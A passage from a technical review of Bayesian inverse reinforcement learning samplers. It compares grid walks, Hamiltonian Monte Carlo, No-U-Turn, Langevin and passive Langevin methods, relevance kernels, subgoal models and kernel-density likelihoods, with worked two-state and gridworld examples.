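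The test of proposal scales also leaves convergence in doubt. Scales of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all gave three groups and identical index values, but the runs used the same random seed, so their agreement is not evidence of convergence. Katupilla and Lakshminath chose 0.01 for the main run. Even if the chain accepted every proposal, 500 steps of this size would typically move a weight by only 0.22, compared with a prior standard deviation of 1. Moving one standard deviation would take about 10,000 sweeps, unless a new group started with weights drawn from the prior.

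The main run grouped the demonstrations correctly but recovered inaccurate rewards. The average distance between the true and recovered weights, after scaling both to length 1, was 1.355. Two such vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart, so the recovered weights pointed in directions nearly unrelated to the true ones. A simpler method that fitted a single reward to all the demonstrations had a smaller error, 1.194. Slow mixing is one possible cause of the main run's error. Another is that the default grid contained no blue or yellow objects, so the weights for those colours had no effect on behaviour and could not be learned.

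Katupilla and Lakshminath also divided the trajectories among several processors and merged the results after each sweep. Using eight processors cut the running time for 100 sweeps from 41.2 to 8.6 seconds. But the index fell from 0.800 with one processor to 0.140 with eight and 0.035 with 16. The merge rule treats two groups as the same only if their weights agree to within 0.000001. Each processor makes its own random proposals, so a single accepted step of about 0.01 is enough to make copies of the same group look different. With 16 processors, the program counted between 16 and 18 groups.

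They propose to fix this by having one process update all the weights and send them to the workers. Running a complete chain on each processor would avoid merging and provide the independent chains that R-hat requires, but it would not shorten the burn-in.

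## How do gradients help, in Hamiltonian and Langevin samplers?

A random walk proposes steps without regard to the shape of the posterior, so on a narrow ridge most of its long steps land where the density is tiny. The gradient of the log posterior gives the direction in which the density rises and how steeply it rises. A sampler can use this information to follow the ridge over a long path. In inverse reinforcement learning, the gradient takes little extra computation once the planning problem is solved, but each point where the sampler needs a gradient requires a new planning step.

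### The gradient of the log posterior

For a fixed policy, the values are V = M R, where M is the matrix (I - gamma T)^-1. The Q-values are linear in the rewards too:

Q(s,a) = sum over states j of m_j(s,a) × R(j).

The coefficient m_j(s,a) is the expected discounted number of visits to state j when the agent starts in s, takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. It is therefore the derivative of Q(s,a) with respect to R(j). The vector m(s,a) is the sum of a vector with 1 in position s and 0 elsewhere, and gamma times the average of the rows of M over the possible next states. While the policy stays optimal, the entries of m(s,a) are also the derivatives of Q*(s,a).

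The log-likelihood of one demonstration is alpha Q*(s,a) minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(alpha Q*(s,a')) over all actions a'. Its gradient is

alpha × ( m(s,a) - [sum over a' of p(a'|s) m(s,a')] ),

where p(a'|s) is the Boltzmann probability of action a'. The gradient raises the reward of states that the demonstrated action reaches more often than the model's average choice does, and it lowers the reward of states that the action reaches less often. If the model already gives the demonstrated action a probability close to 1, the two terms nearly cancel and the demonstration has little further influence. A Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation sigma adds -R(j)/sigma^2 for each state j.

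In the two-state example at R = (0,1), with gamma = 0.5 and alpha = 2, the visit vector for moving out of state 0 is (1, 1). For staying it is (1.5, 0.5), because the agent collects R0 twice before it leaves. The model gives these actions probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, so its average visit vector is about (1.13, 0.87). Each observed "move" therefore contributes (-0.269, 0.269) to the gradient, and each observed "stay" contributes (0.731, -0.731). With 73 moves and 27 stays, these contributions almost cancel at this point, which is on top of the ridge.

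The entries of each likelihood gradient sum to zero because every visit vector has the same total, 1/(1 - gamma). The gradient therefore has no component that raises or lowers all the rewards equally, and only the prior acts in that direction.

A program can handle all the demonstrations at once by adding up their weights on the possible next states and then multiplying the resulting row by M, which takes N^2 multiplications, or 20,736 for 144 states. Estimating the same gradient by changing one reward at a time would take 144 additional planning steps.

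### Kinks where the optimal policy changes

Choi and Kim proved that V* and Q* are differentiable almost everywhere, a result they partly credit to Neu and Szepesvári. The exceptions lie on the boundaries between regions of reward space with different optimal policies. Two policies are equally good on such a boundary, so Q* is continuous there, but its slope can change abruptly.

In the earlier example, the expert can give up a certain reward to open a door and then take the better of two prizes, x and y. The value of opening the door is max(x,y). Its gradient with respect to (x,y) is (1,0) when x is larger and (0,1) when y is larger. On the straight line from (3,2) to (2,3), the value falls from 3 to 2.5, turns sharply at x = y, and rises to 3 again. The log-likelihood has a V-shaped valley at x = y if the expert opens the door, and a sharp ridge there if the expert leaves it shut.

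The likelihood can be smooth even where the optimal policy changes. In the two-state example, V* has a kink at R0 = R1, but the difference between the two Q-values in state 0 is gamma (R1 - R0) everywhere, so the likelihood is smooth. In larger problems, a kink is small if the demonstrated choices and their alternatives rarely lead to the state where the best action changes.

Kinks make gradient-based proposals less accurate, because a step that crosses a kink uses the slope from the side where it started. An acceptance step corrects for this by rejecting more proposals, but samplers that lack one have an additional error near each kink. A grid walk is unaffected because it uses only densities. Replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth function would remove the kinks, but it would also change the model of the expert.

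### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Duane and colleagues introduced Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) in 1987 for simulations in physics. It treats the reward vector as the position of a particle sliding without friction over a surface whose height is the negative log posterior. The particle speeds up as it moves towards more probable rewards and slows down as it moves away from them.

1. Draw a momentum for each reward from a standard normal distribution, giving a vector p.
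2. Take L "leapfrog" steps of size eps. In each one, add (eps/2) × the gradient at R to p, then add eps × p to R, then add (eps/2) × the gradient at the new R to p.
3. Compute the energy H, which is minus the log posterior plus half the sum of the squared momenta, at both ends of the path. Move to the end point with probability min(1, exp(H_start - H_end)), and otherwise stay.

If the sampler followed the particle's path exactly, H would stay constant and the chain would accept every proposal. Leapfrog steps only approximate that path, so H changes slightly, and the acceptance step corrects for the change. The acceptance rule needs no other correction factor, because leapfrog steps preserve volume and the same steps lead back to the start if the final momentum is reversed.

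In the two-state example with one observed move and a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1, the gradient of the log posterior at (0,1) is (-0.269, -0.731). If HMC draws the momentum (1,1) and takes a single leapfrog step with eps = 0.5, the first half-step reduces the momentum to (0.933, 0.817), the position moves to (0.466, 1.409), and the second half-step reduces the momentum to (0.746, 0.535). The total energy rises from 1.813 to 1.852, so the chain accepts the new position with probability 0.96. A symmetric random walk that proposed the same point would accept it with probability 0.54, because the posterior density there is lower. HMC accepts it more often because the drop in kinetic energy offsets most of the rise in potential energy, which is the negative log posterior.

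Gradients help more on a long ridge. With 100 observations and a prior standard deviation of 10, the posterior in the two-state example has a standard deviation of about 0.16 across the ridge and 10 along it, measured as distances in the plane of R0 and R1. Leapfrog steps become unstable when the step size eps is more than twice the smallest standard deviation, here 0.32. With eps = 0.16, a particle with typical momentum takes about 98 steps to travel one standard deviation along the ridge. PolicyWalk's grid moves needed about 5,700 proposals to travel the same distance. The number of leapfrog steps grows with the ratio of the ridge's length to its width, while the number of random-walk steps grows with the square of that ratio.

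HMC also speeds up sampling of rewards that the demonstrations barely constrain, because every leapfrog step moves all of them at once. In the 144-state example with a prior standard deviation of 10, the grid walk took about 57,600 steps to produce one effective draw of such a reward. If the narrowest direction of the posterior allows a step size of eps = 1, HMC needs a path of about 16 leapfrog steps to do the same.

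A steep edge in the posterior reduces this gain by forcing short steps everywhere. Bajgar and colleagues found one in their nine-state gridworld, where the joint distribution of two rewards stops abruptly at a particular ratio between them. Kinks have a similar effect. When a path crosses a kink, the energy error can reach half the product of eps, the speed across the kink and the change in slope. In the prize example with a certain reward of 3 and alpha = 10, the slope measured along the path changes by about 7 at (3,3). At speed 1, a step of 0.1 can add 0.35 to the energy, which lowers the acceptance probability to 0.70. Halving the step halves this error and raises the probability to 0.84. On a smooth stretch, halving the step would reduce the error of a single step by a factor of about eight.

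HMC still has trouble moving between separate peaks. In the prize example with a very large alpha, a particle that starts at the peak (3,0) needs a kinetic energy of at least 4.5 to cross the low-density corner between the peaks. Its two standard normal momenta provide that much energy in 1.1% of iterations, and most of those particles head in the wrong direction. With a guaranteed reward of 5, the particle has enough energy in only about one iteration in 270,000.

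The uniform prior used in 2007 confines the rewards to a box. The gradient inside the box contains no information about where the boundary is, so a long path often leaves the box and is rejected. A program can instead reflect the path at the boundary or replace each reward with an unbounded transformed variable. The Gaussian prior that Bajgar and colleagues used has no boundary.

### The No-U-Turn rule

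In plain HMC, the user must choose the number of leapfrog steps, L. If L is too small, each path is short and the chain moves like a random walk again. If L is too large, the particle turns round and the program spends planning steps returning it to where it began. The best path length differs between ridges and can differ between parts of the same posterior.

Hoffman and Gelman's No-U-Turn sampler, published in 2014, chooses the length during each iteration. It starts with one leapfrog step and then repeatedly doubles the path, each time extending it forwards or backwards in time at random. After each doubling it checks both ends. Let R- and R+ be the two end positions and p- and p+ their momenta. The program stops when

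(R+ - R-) · p- < 0 or (R+ - R-) · p+ < 0,

because continuing at that end would then bring the two ends closer together. It applies the same check to the halves of the path, the quarters and so on. This prevents the program from choosing a point from which it would have stopped earlier, which would bias the chain. It then picks the next reward vector at random from the points on the path, favouring those with lower energy.

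After j doublings, the path contains 2^j - 1 leapfrog steps. Common implementations allow at most ten doublings, or 1,023 steps. They also adjust eps during warm-up until the average acceptance probability reaches a target, often 0.8.

Many programs can also learn a "mass matrix" during warm-up, which gives each reward its own scale of movement. Without it, the narrowest direction of the posterior limits the step size in all the others. For their simulated control tasks, Bajgar and colleagues tuned the step size but not the mass matrix. In the two-state example, the ridge runs diagonally and has the same width in R0 as in R1, so giving each reward its own scale would not help. A full mass matrix would help because it also contains the correlations between rewards.

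### PolicyWalk-HMC

Bajgar and colleagues built PolicyWalk-HMC as a baseline for ValueWalk, their sampler over optimal values. ValueWalk uses HMC, so comparing it only with the original PolicyWalk, which moves on a grid, would not have separated the benefit of HMC from the benefit of sampling values. Like PolicyWalk, PolicyWalk-HMC samples rewards, but it treats them as continuous and updates them using HMC with the No-U-Turn rule.

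At each leapfrog step, PolicyWalk-HMC finds the optimal policy for the current rewards, computes the Q-values by matrix multiplication and differentiates that calculation with respect to R. The matrix contains the optimal policy, which also depends on R, but PolicyWalk-HMC treats the policy as constant. Bajgar and colleagues justify this by noting that the policy's derivative with respect to R is zero almost everywhere, because a small change in the rewards usually leaves every state's best action the same.

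The optimal values change continuously with the reward even where the policy jumps, because the old and new actions are equally good at the moment of the switch. The gradient is therefore exact everywhere except on the kinks, where a chain of continuous rewards lands with probability zero. Without this continuity, having a derivative almost everywhere would not be enough. A function made of flat steps has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, and a sampler that relied on it would miss all the jumps.

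A path of L leapfrog steps needs L planning steps, one for each, because the program already has the gradient at the starting point from the previous iteration. Bajgar and colleagues ran 1,100 iterations on the nine-state gridworld, including warm-up, but they do not report the path lengths. If the average path had 15 leapfrog steps, the run took 16,500 planning steps, compared with a million for the grid walk, which took one per sample. If every path had reached the usual limit of 1,023 leapfrog steps, the run would have taken about 1.1 million planning steps.

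A leapfrog step also requires more arithmetic than a grid move, because all the rewards change. With 144 states, four actions and a full transition table, a grid move takes about 83,000 multiplications when the old policy stays optimal, and a leapfrog step takes about 124,000, including the gradient. If the grid walk stores the products that speed up its optimality check, its move takes only 720 multiplications, and the leapfrog step takes over 170 times as many. In Bajgar and colleagues' timings, PolicyWalk was barely faster with HMC than with the grid walk at nine states, but about 13 times as fast at 144.

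Plain HMC could save planning steps by using an approximate gradient along the path. It would still sample from the right posterior, provided the program always used the same approximate gradient at the same reward vector and planned exactly at both ends of the path. The path would follow the posterior less closely, however, so the chain would reject more proposals. Reusing the policy from the start of each path does not meet the first condition, because the reverse path would start with a different policy and follow a different route. The No-U-Turn sampler would save less, since it requires the exact energy of every point it might choose.

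### Langevin samplers

A Langevin sampler takes one step along the gradient and adds Gaussian noise:

R' = R + h × (gradient at R) + sqrt(2h) × w,

where h is the step size and w contains an independent standard normal number for each reward. Without the noise, this would be the kind of gradient ascent that Choi and Kim use to find the peak of the posterior. The noise keeps the chain moving around the peak, and the factor sqrt(2h) sets the balance so that, for very small h, the chain visits rewards in proportion to their posterior density. Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, present this update as a discrete approximation to a random process in continuous time, the Langevin diffusion.

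The Langevin update gives the same proposal as HMC with a single leapfrog step of size eps = sqrt(2h). The worked step from (0,1) to (0.466, 1.409) is therefore also a Langevin proposal, with h = 0.125 and noise (1,1). Unlike HMC with longer paths, the Langevin sampler draws a new direction after every step, so it moves along a flat ridge as a random walk. The table compares the samplers on the ridge of the two-state example with 100 observations.

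| Sampler | Step | Steps needed to travel one standard deviation along the ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Grid walk | delta = 0.25 | 5,700 |
| Langevin | h = 0.0128 (eps = 0.16) | 3,900 |
| HMC | eps = 0.16 | 98 |

The gradient helps a Langevin sampler more when there are many rewards whose posteriors have similar widths. In standard theory for smooth densities with N independent coordinates, the number of steps per independent draw grows in proportion to N for a random walk, N^(1/3) for a corrected Langevin sampler and N^(1/4) for HMC. Going from nine to 144 rewards would multiply the steps by 16, 2.5 and 2 respectively. Reward posteriors have correlations and kinks, so these figures are only a rough guide.

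For any fixed h, the plain update samples from a slightly wrong distribution. If the posterior of a reward is Gaussian with variance sigma^2, the chain settles at a variance of

sigma^2 / (1 - h / (2 sigma^2)).

On the ridge, h = 0.0128 makes the variance across the ridge 34% too large, while the error along it is below 0.01%. Reducing the error across the ridge to 1% requires a step about 25 times smaller, and the chain then takes about 100,000 steps to travel one standard deviation along the ridge. The formula breaks down at h = 2 sigma^2. At h = 4 sigma^2 or more, each step overshoots the peak by at least three times the original distance.

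A Metropolis-Hastings step removes this bias. Because the gradient makes some steps more likely than their reverse, the chain accepts R' with probability

min(1, [p(R'|D) × q(R'→R)] / [p(R|D) × q(R→R')]),

where q(R→R') is proportional to exp(-|R' - R - h × (gradient at R)|^2 / (4h)). In the worked example, this gives the same 0.96 as the energy rule of HMC.

Leaving out the correction saves almost no time here, though it can in some other applications. The correction needs the density and the gradient at R'. Both follow from Q*, which an uncorrected sampler must also compute before its next step from R'. So in a finite MDP with exact planning, there is little reason to accept the bias.

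The stochastic-gradient form replaces the exact gradient with a noisy estimate, usually computed from a random subset of the data. As Krishnamurthy and Yin describe, Welling and Teh used it in 2011 to sample from Bayesian posteriors given large datasets. Gradient noise with variance v widens the distribution further, multiplying the chain's variance by another factor of 1 + h v/2.

In a finite MDP, using a random subset of the demonstrations does not avoid most of the computation either, because the program still has to plan for the new reward vector. The demonstrations affect the likelihood only through the number of times each action occurs in each state, so with 144 states and four actions, 576 counts summarise any number of demonstrations. Noisy gradients would make more sense if the program estimated the visit vectors by simulation, but then errors in the action probabilities could bias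 the gradient as well as add noise.

Krishnamurthy and Yin mention that the diffusion can be sped up by multiplying the gradient by I + S, where S is a skew-symmetric matrix (S^T = -S). This leaves the target distribution unchanged, and they found faster convergence in their examples. The extra multiplication takes N^2 operations per step, while their method otherwise needs only N. In a reward sampler, this would be a small addition compared with the planning step. However, the usual Metropolis-Hastings correction would undo at least part of the benefit, because it forces moves between each pair of points to be equally frequent in both directions at equilibrium.

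### Learning an objective from other agents' gradients

Krishnamurthy and Yin use Langevin dynamics to reconstruct the payoff function of agents that are still learning, which is a different problem from Bayesian inference of rewards from demonstrations. Each agent has a vector of N parameters, theta, and runs a stochastic gradient algorithm to maximise an expected payoff R(theta). (This R is a function of the agent's parameters, not the list of state rewards.) Agents occasionally restart from a random point with density q. An observer sees the successive values of theta, recovers a noisy gradient from each change, and has to reconstruct the whole function R(theta) from these gradients.

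An ordinary Langevin sampler could do this if it could ask for the gradient at its own current point, u. The observer cannot ask, and gets gradients only at the points the agents happen to visit. Krishnamurthy and Yin therefore call the method passive. It gives each gradient a weight that depends on the distance between theta and u:

weight = kernel((theta - u) / Delta) / Delta^N.

The kernel is a symmetric bump, such as a Gaussian density, and Delta sets its width. Write g(theta) for the observed gradient. The observer then updates its point by

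u' = u + mu × q(u) × [ (beta/2) × weight × g(theta) + (gradient of q at u) ] + sqrt(mu) × q(u) × w,

where mu is the observer's step size, beta is the agents' step size divided by mu, and w is standard normal noise.

The density q appears because the agents supply more gradients in some places than in others. Averaged over starting points drawn from q, and with a very narrow kernel, the weighted gradient equals q(u) times the gradient of R at u. The average drift is then

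(beta/2) × q^2 × (gradient of R) + q × (gradient of q).

A diffusion with noise q keeps a density f unchanged if the drift times f equals half the gradient of q^2 f. This drift meets that condition when f = exp(beta R), so the points u settle into a distribution proportional to exp(beta R(u)). The logarithm of their density gives R up to an additive constant and the factor beta. Without the terms in q, the distribution would depend on both R and q, and their effects would be hard to separate.

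Krishnamurthy and Yin prove that, as mu goes to zero, the path of u converges in distribution to this diffusion. Delta must also shrink, but slowly enough that mu / Delta^N goes to zero. The theorem assumes a smooth payoff and does not give the number of steps the observer needs. Because the step size stays constant, the method can also follow a payoff function that changes over time.

The points u appear often where the payoff is high. Their spread describes the shape of R(theta), not the observer's uncertainty about it, so they are not draws from a reward posterior. The method uses no prior over payoff functions and no model of how an expert chooses actions, and it needs no planning. If the agents are maximising the log posterior of some statistical model and beta is 1, the points are draws from that posterior, which is over the agents' parameters, not over reward functions.

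#### Tests in two and 124 dimensions

In the first test, 100,000 agents each took 100 gradient steps on a two-peaked function of two parameters. Krishnamurthy and Yin compared the passive sampler with an ordinary Langevin sampler that could evaluate gradients at any point. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the difference was 0.012 for one parameter and 0.020 for the other. This is close agreement, but the passive sampler used ten million observed gradients for two parameters.

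Another test used a decision process with two states, two actions and a constraint on average cost. The agents adjusted the probability of each action, and the sampler traced the C-shaped set of policies that just satisfied the constraint. Krishnamurthy and Yin judged the match from plots. The sampler recovered the long-run payoff of each policy, including a penalty for breaking the constraint, but not the separate state rewards that PolicyWalk infers.

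The kernel works poorly when there are many parameters. In 124 dimensions, two independent draws from a standard normal distribution are typically about 16 units apart. With a Gaussian kernel of width 0.1, a gradient observed that far away has essentially no weight, so u hardly ever receives useful information. The condition on mu is just as severe, since Delta^N is 10^-124 for Delta = 0.1 and N = 124. Krishnamurthy and Yin accept that the basic method would need too many iterations to be practical here.

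Their alternative takes a weighted average of many gradients before each update. It also does not require q to be known. They tested it on a logistic regression with 124 parameters, using 100 gradients per update. It performed similarly to a sampler that received gradients evaluated very close to its own point. A version that ignored the distance between theta and u did very poorly.

The reported set-up makes this success somewhat puzzling. If the 100 points are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the nearest one is typically more than nine units from u, even when u is at the centre. A kernel of width 0.1 would give nearly all the weight to that one distant point. The gradients may vary so slowly across the space that the distant point's gradient is good enough, but the test does not show that the averaging would work for a payoff with more structure.

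#### Finite-sample bounds

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics*, ask how close the basic method gets after a finite number of steps. They measure closeness by the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The user picks an accuracy parameter eta, which fixes a maximum step size and a number of iterations k:

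mu ≤ (eta / log(1/eta))^2 and k × mu = beta × c × log(1/eta).

Here c is a constant that is larger when the diffusion converges more slowly. With a sufficiently narrow kernel and a suitable starting density q, the distance is at most

eta × [constants] + eta × sqrt(10 c N log(1/eta)).

For eta = 0.01, the largest allowed step is about 0.0000047 and the number of iterations is about 980,000 × beta × c. For eta = 0.001, the number of iterations is about 340 times higher. The larger obstacle is c, because Snow and Krishnamurthy's bound on it grows exponentially with N. They also point out that, for common kernels such as the Gaussian, the required width shrinks exponentially with the dimension.

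The theorem also places demanding conditions on the agents. The scale of their starting density must lie between mu^2 and mu^1.5. At eta = 0.01, all the agents would have to start within roughly a hundred-millionth of a unit of the same point, and a passive observer has no control over where they start. Two of the assumptions also conflict if the parameters can take any value, because one limits the slope of the agents' cost function everywhere and the other requires the slope to keep growing far from the origin. Taken literally, then, the theorem covers only bounded sets of parameters. It also requires the slope to change smoothly, so it would not apply directly to a function with kinks, such as the log posterior in the prize example.

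To recover the cost function itself, the observer must also estimate a density from the sampled points. Snow and Krishnamurthy give a second bound for this step, again on a bounded set. They leave analysis of the weighted-average version, which is designed for many parameters, to future work.

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, presents the passive method as a way to infer what an adversary's adaptive sensor, such as a radar, is optimising. The chapter on Langevin dynamics draws heavily on the 2021 paper and gives only the asymptotic analysis. Krishnamurthy describes the monograph as work in progress and plans to add a chapter on finite samples.

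## Can a sampler solve fewer or smaller planning problems?

Gradient-based samplers need fewer steps than a grid walk, but they still solve a planning problem at every step. Other researchers have tried to solve fewer or smaller planning problems. Some of their methods still sample from the original posterior, while others approximate it or replace it with the posterior of a simpler model.

### Concentrating on states near the demonstrations

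PolicyWalk takes as many steps on states far from the demonstrations as on states near them. In *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, Michini and How (2012) proposed taking fewer steps on the distant states. Michini's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (2013), describes the algorithm and its tests in full.

The user supplies a kernel k(s,s'), a function that measures how similar two states are. The program then gives each state a relevance

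rho(s) = [sum over the demonstrated states s' of k(s,s')] / Z,

where Z makes the largest relevance equal to 1. To propose a new reward vector, it picks a state at random and keeps it with probability rho(s), or else picks again. It then raises or lowers that state's reward by delta, as PolicyWalk does. A constant kernel turns the method back into PolicyWalk. Michini used exp(-distance^2 / (2 × width^2)), with distances measured in grid cells.

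The second change is a cooling schedule, borrowed from simulated annealing, a method for finding the maximum of a function. The chain accepts a candidate with probability

min(1, [p(R'|D) / p(R|D)]^(1/T)),

and the temperature T falls as the chain runs, which makes downhill moves increasingly rare.

Michini tested both changes in Room World, a 15-by-15 grid with walls that form five rooms. The true reward is positive in one corner room, negative in the central room and zero elsewhere. A simulated expert, which took the best action 95% of the time and a random one otherwise, supplied 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each. After every iteration, Michini computed the optimal policy for the current reward vector and counted how many of the 5,000 demonstrated actions differed from it.

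PolicyWalk's count of disagreements levelled off at roughly 500 after about 600 iterations. Cooling alone reached the same level about three times as fast. Cooling and the relevance kernel together were about ten times as fast as PolicyWalk and ended with about half as many disagreements. A kernel of width 0.1 converged sooner than one of width 1, but to a worse result. The better results are close to the best one could expect, because the expert's random actions were wrong about three times in four, which makes about 190 mistakes that even the true reward would not explain.

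These curves show how quickly a chain finds a reward vector that fits the demonstrations, which is easier than exploring the posterior. In 600 iterations, PolicyWalk makes fewer than three proposals, on average, for the reward of each of the 225 cells, so it can't have explored much of the posterior. Michini also scored the current reward vector at each iteration rather than the posterior mean, which Ramachandran and Amir recommend.

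The relevance kernel on its own does not change the posterior. The probability of picking a state doesn't depend on the current rewards, so the chain is as likely to propose a step as its reverse, and the Metropolis-Hastings rule needs no correction. If every state has some relevance, a long enough chain will sample all the rewards correctly. But with a width of 0.1, a cell next to the nearest visited cell has a kernel value of e^-50, or about 2 × 10^-22. In practice, that cell's reward stays at its starting value, the peak of the prior, and the chain samples the other rewards as if this value were known.

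Suppose the program does this in the two-state example, with one observed move from state 0, alpha = 2 and R1 fixed at 0. If R0 is uniform between -1 and 1, the probability that state 1 is better is 62%, compared with 65% when both rewards vary. The error in this probability is small, but the samples contain no uncertainty about R1, which would be a serious defect for a planner meant to act cautiously in places the expert never visited. Giving every state a minimum relevance, such as 0.05, would let every reward change and still direct most proposals to the states near the demonstrations.

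Cooling changes the target distribution. Michini set the exponent on the posterior, 1/T, to 25 + i/50 at iteration i, so it rose from 25 to 45 over 1,000 iterations. An exponent of 25 has the same effect on the likelihood as observing every demonstration 25 times, and it also sharpens the prior. In the two-state example, the ordinary chain accepts a step from (0,1) back to (0,0) with probability 0.684. With an exponent of 25, it would accept that step about once in 13,000 attempts. The cooled chain therefore searches for the peak of the posterior, and its samples are much too narrowly spread to represent uncertainty about the reward.

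### Giving the reward fewer unknowns

A more common way to shorten the chain is to describe each state by a few features, such as its distance from a road or the colour of a nearby object, and to write the reward as

R(s) = w_1 phi_1(s) + ... + w_q phi_q(s).

The reward is a linear combination of known features phi, and the chain samples only the q weights. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* notes that most earlier methods used such combinations. If the steps and priors are comparable, replacing 576 rewards with 36 weights cuts the steps a grid walk needs for barely constrained unknowns by a factor of about 16. The weights also carry information to states the expert never visited, if those states share features with visited ones.

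The planning problem stays the same size whether the rewards come from 36 weights or from 576 separate numbers. With 576 states, one dense solution of the value equations takes about 64 million multiplications in either case. The program can still reuse the old policy when that policy remains optimal.

All of this assumes that the features contain everything the expert cares about. If they omit something, more demonstrations can narrow the posterior around the wrong weights. A nonlinear reward can also have few unknowns. *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses a gridworld in which the reward is an S-shaped function of the number of coins in a cell, with only three parameters. The *Nonlinear* paper learns how the reward depends on the features with a Gaussian process, a flexible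 probability model for unknown functions.

### Sampling the expert's rationality as well

The samplers described above need a value for alpha, and the wrong value distorts the posterior. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treat alpha as another unknown. Their model has a prior over reward functions and another over the policies an expert with a given reward function might follow. In the version they tested, the expert follows the Boltzmann rule and alpha has a gamma prior, so a reward function and a value of alpha together determine the policy.

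Their first sampler draws a new reward function and a new alpha from the prior, computes the resulting Boltzmann policy, and finds the probability p' that this policy would have produced the observed actions. If p is the same probability for the current sample, the chain accepts the candidate with probability min(1, p'/p). The priors do not appear in this ratio because they cancel against the proposal probabilities. (The published pseudocode has "max" instead of "min", evidently by mistake. Taken literally, it would accept every candidate and return samples from the prior.)

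Proposals from the prior can jump between separate explanations. In the two-prize example, with a certain reward of 3, about one prior draw in 370 makes at least one prize worth 3, and half of those draws land near the other peak. So a chain at one peak would cross to the other after about 740 proposals, without passing through the corner between them.

Such proposals are weak because few prior draws fit a large set of demonstrations. In the two-state example with 100 observations and a prior standard deviation of 10, about 1.6% of draws land on the narrow ridge. With five independent constraints like this one, about one draw in a billion would satisfy them all.

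The second sampler makes smaller moves for state-action pairs that the expert tried more often. It alternates between simulating the rewards that the expert received during the demonstration and sampling the reward function. Suppose each state-action pair gives a reward of 1 with some unknown probability and 0 otherwise, with a uniform prior on that probability. For a pair that the expert tried 100 times, the sampler draws 100 simulated rewards using the current probability. It then proposes a new probability based on those draws, typically within about 0.07 of the old one. For a pair that the expert never tried, it proposes a fresh draw from the prior. Both samplers have the same posterior over rewards and alpha, because summing over the simulated rewards leaves that posterior unchanged.

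Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis compared both samplers with three earlier methods on random MDPs and random mazes, averaging over 100 environments. They report that, under the expert's true reward, the policies computed from their samples outperformed both the other methods' policies and the expert's own. The test favoured their model because the experts followed the Boltzmann rule, as it assumes, and because the version of the 2007 method in the comparison had no normalising sum in its likelihood. The advantage over that method may therefore come from restoring the normaliser rather than from the joint prior.

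Neither sampler reduces the number of planning steps, since each proposal needs one. However, Q* depends on the reward but not on alpha, so after planning for one reward function, a program could try many values of alpha without planning again.

### Planning before the chain starts

If there are only a few possible reward functions, a program can plan for each of them once and look up the results while it samples. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Michini and How (2012) keep the number of reward functions small by splitting the demonstrations into groups and giving each group a single subgoal. A subgoal's reward function is positive in one state and zero everywhere else. Only states that the expert visited can be subgoals, so there are at most as many planning problems as distinct states in the demonstrations.

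The chain then reassigns one observed state-action pair at a time. It chooses an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size times the Boltzmann likelihood of the action under that group's subgoal. It can also start a new group with a randomly chosen subgoal, so the user doesn't need to fix the number of groups. After reassigning the pairs, it samples a new subgoal for each group. The model can explain a round trip, in which the expert visits several places and returns to the start, while a single reward that depends only on the state can't do so properly.

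Michini timed this sampler on a 400-cell grid with five demonstrations of 15 actions each. It planned for all the subgoals in 15.3 seconds, then ran ten iterations at 0.21 seconds each, for a total of 17.4 seconds. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning took 344 seconds for 105 iterations, or 3.27 seconds each. The subgoal sampler may have solved as many as 75 planning problems, which is not far below 105, so most of the difference must come from the time per problem. Michini warns that the programs were not optimised and that the timings show only general trends. The subgoal method could be the slower of the two when there are many demonstrated states and only one true goal.

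#### Planning for only part of the environment

Michini also made each planning problem smaller with real-time dynamic programming. The program starts with the demonstrated states and the states reachable from them in one step, and runs value iteration only on this set. It then simulates the best policy from a randomly chosen demonstrated state and adds any new states the simulation reaches, along with their neighbours. It repeats these steps until a simulation reaches no new states.

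The tests used grids of 100 to 1,000,000 cells. On small grids, the simulations made the method slower than ordinary value iteration. Above 1,000 cells, it was roughly ten times as fast, and the learned policy differed from the expert only slightly more often. Michini did not run full value iteration on the largest grid because it would have taken weeks. Planning for different subgoals in parallel on 25 processor cores reduced the time further.

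This partial planning introduces errors because the program may miss a better route through states outside its set. But the program computes each subgoal's values once and stores them, so the density of a given sample never changes. The chain therefore has a fixed target distribution, which is close to the intended posterior if the omitted states have little effect on the expert's choices.

#### Estimating the likelihood from solved examples

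For rewards that vary continuously, no program can plan for every possibility in advance. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, plan for a selection of reward functions and interpolate between them. They simulate agents that act optimally for known rewards, which gives a training set of m triples (s_j, a_j, R_j). The estimated likelihood of an expert's state-action pair is

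p(s,a | R) = [sum over j of K((s,a), (s_j,a_j)) × K'(R, R_j)] / [sum over j of K'(R, R_j)].

The kernel K is large when two state-action pairs are similar, and K' is large when two rewards are similar. The formula therefore measures how often agents with rewards near R did something like what the expert did. The method needs planning only to build the training set, and needs none if suitable simulations already exist. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo then samples from the estimated posterior.

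The two-state example shows what the reward kernel does. Take two training agents that each make one decision in state 0. The agent with rewards (0,1) moves and the agent with rewards (1,0) stays. Let K count only exact matches, and let K' be exp(-distance^2 / (2h^2)) with h = 1. The estimated likelihood of "move" is then

1 / (1 + exp(-(R1 - R0))),

which is exactly the Boltzmann likelihood for alpha = 2. With h = 0.5, it would match the Boltzmann likelihood for alpha = 8. Both training agents are perfectly rational, so the softness of the estimate comes only from the kernel. The user still has to decide how strongly each observation counts, but does so by choosing a bandwidth instead of alpha.

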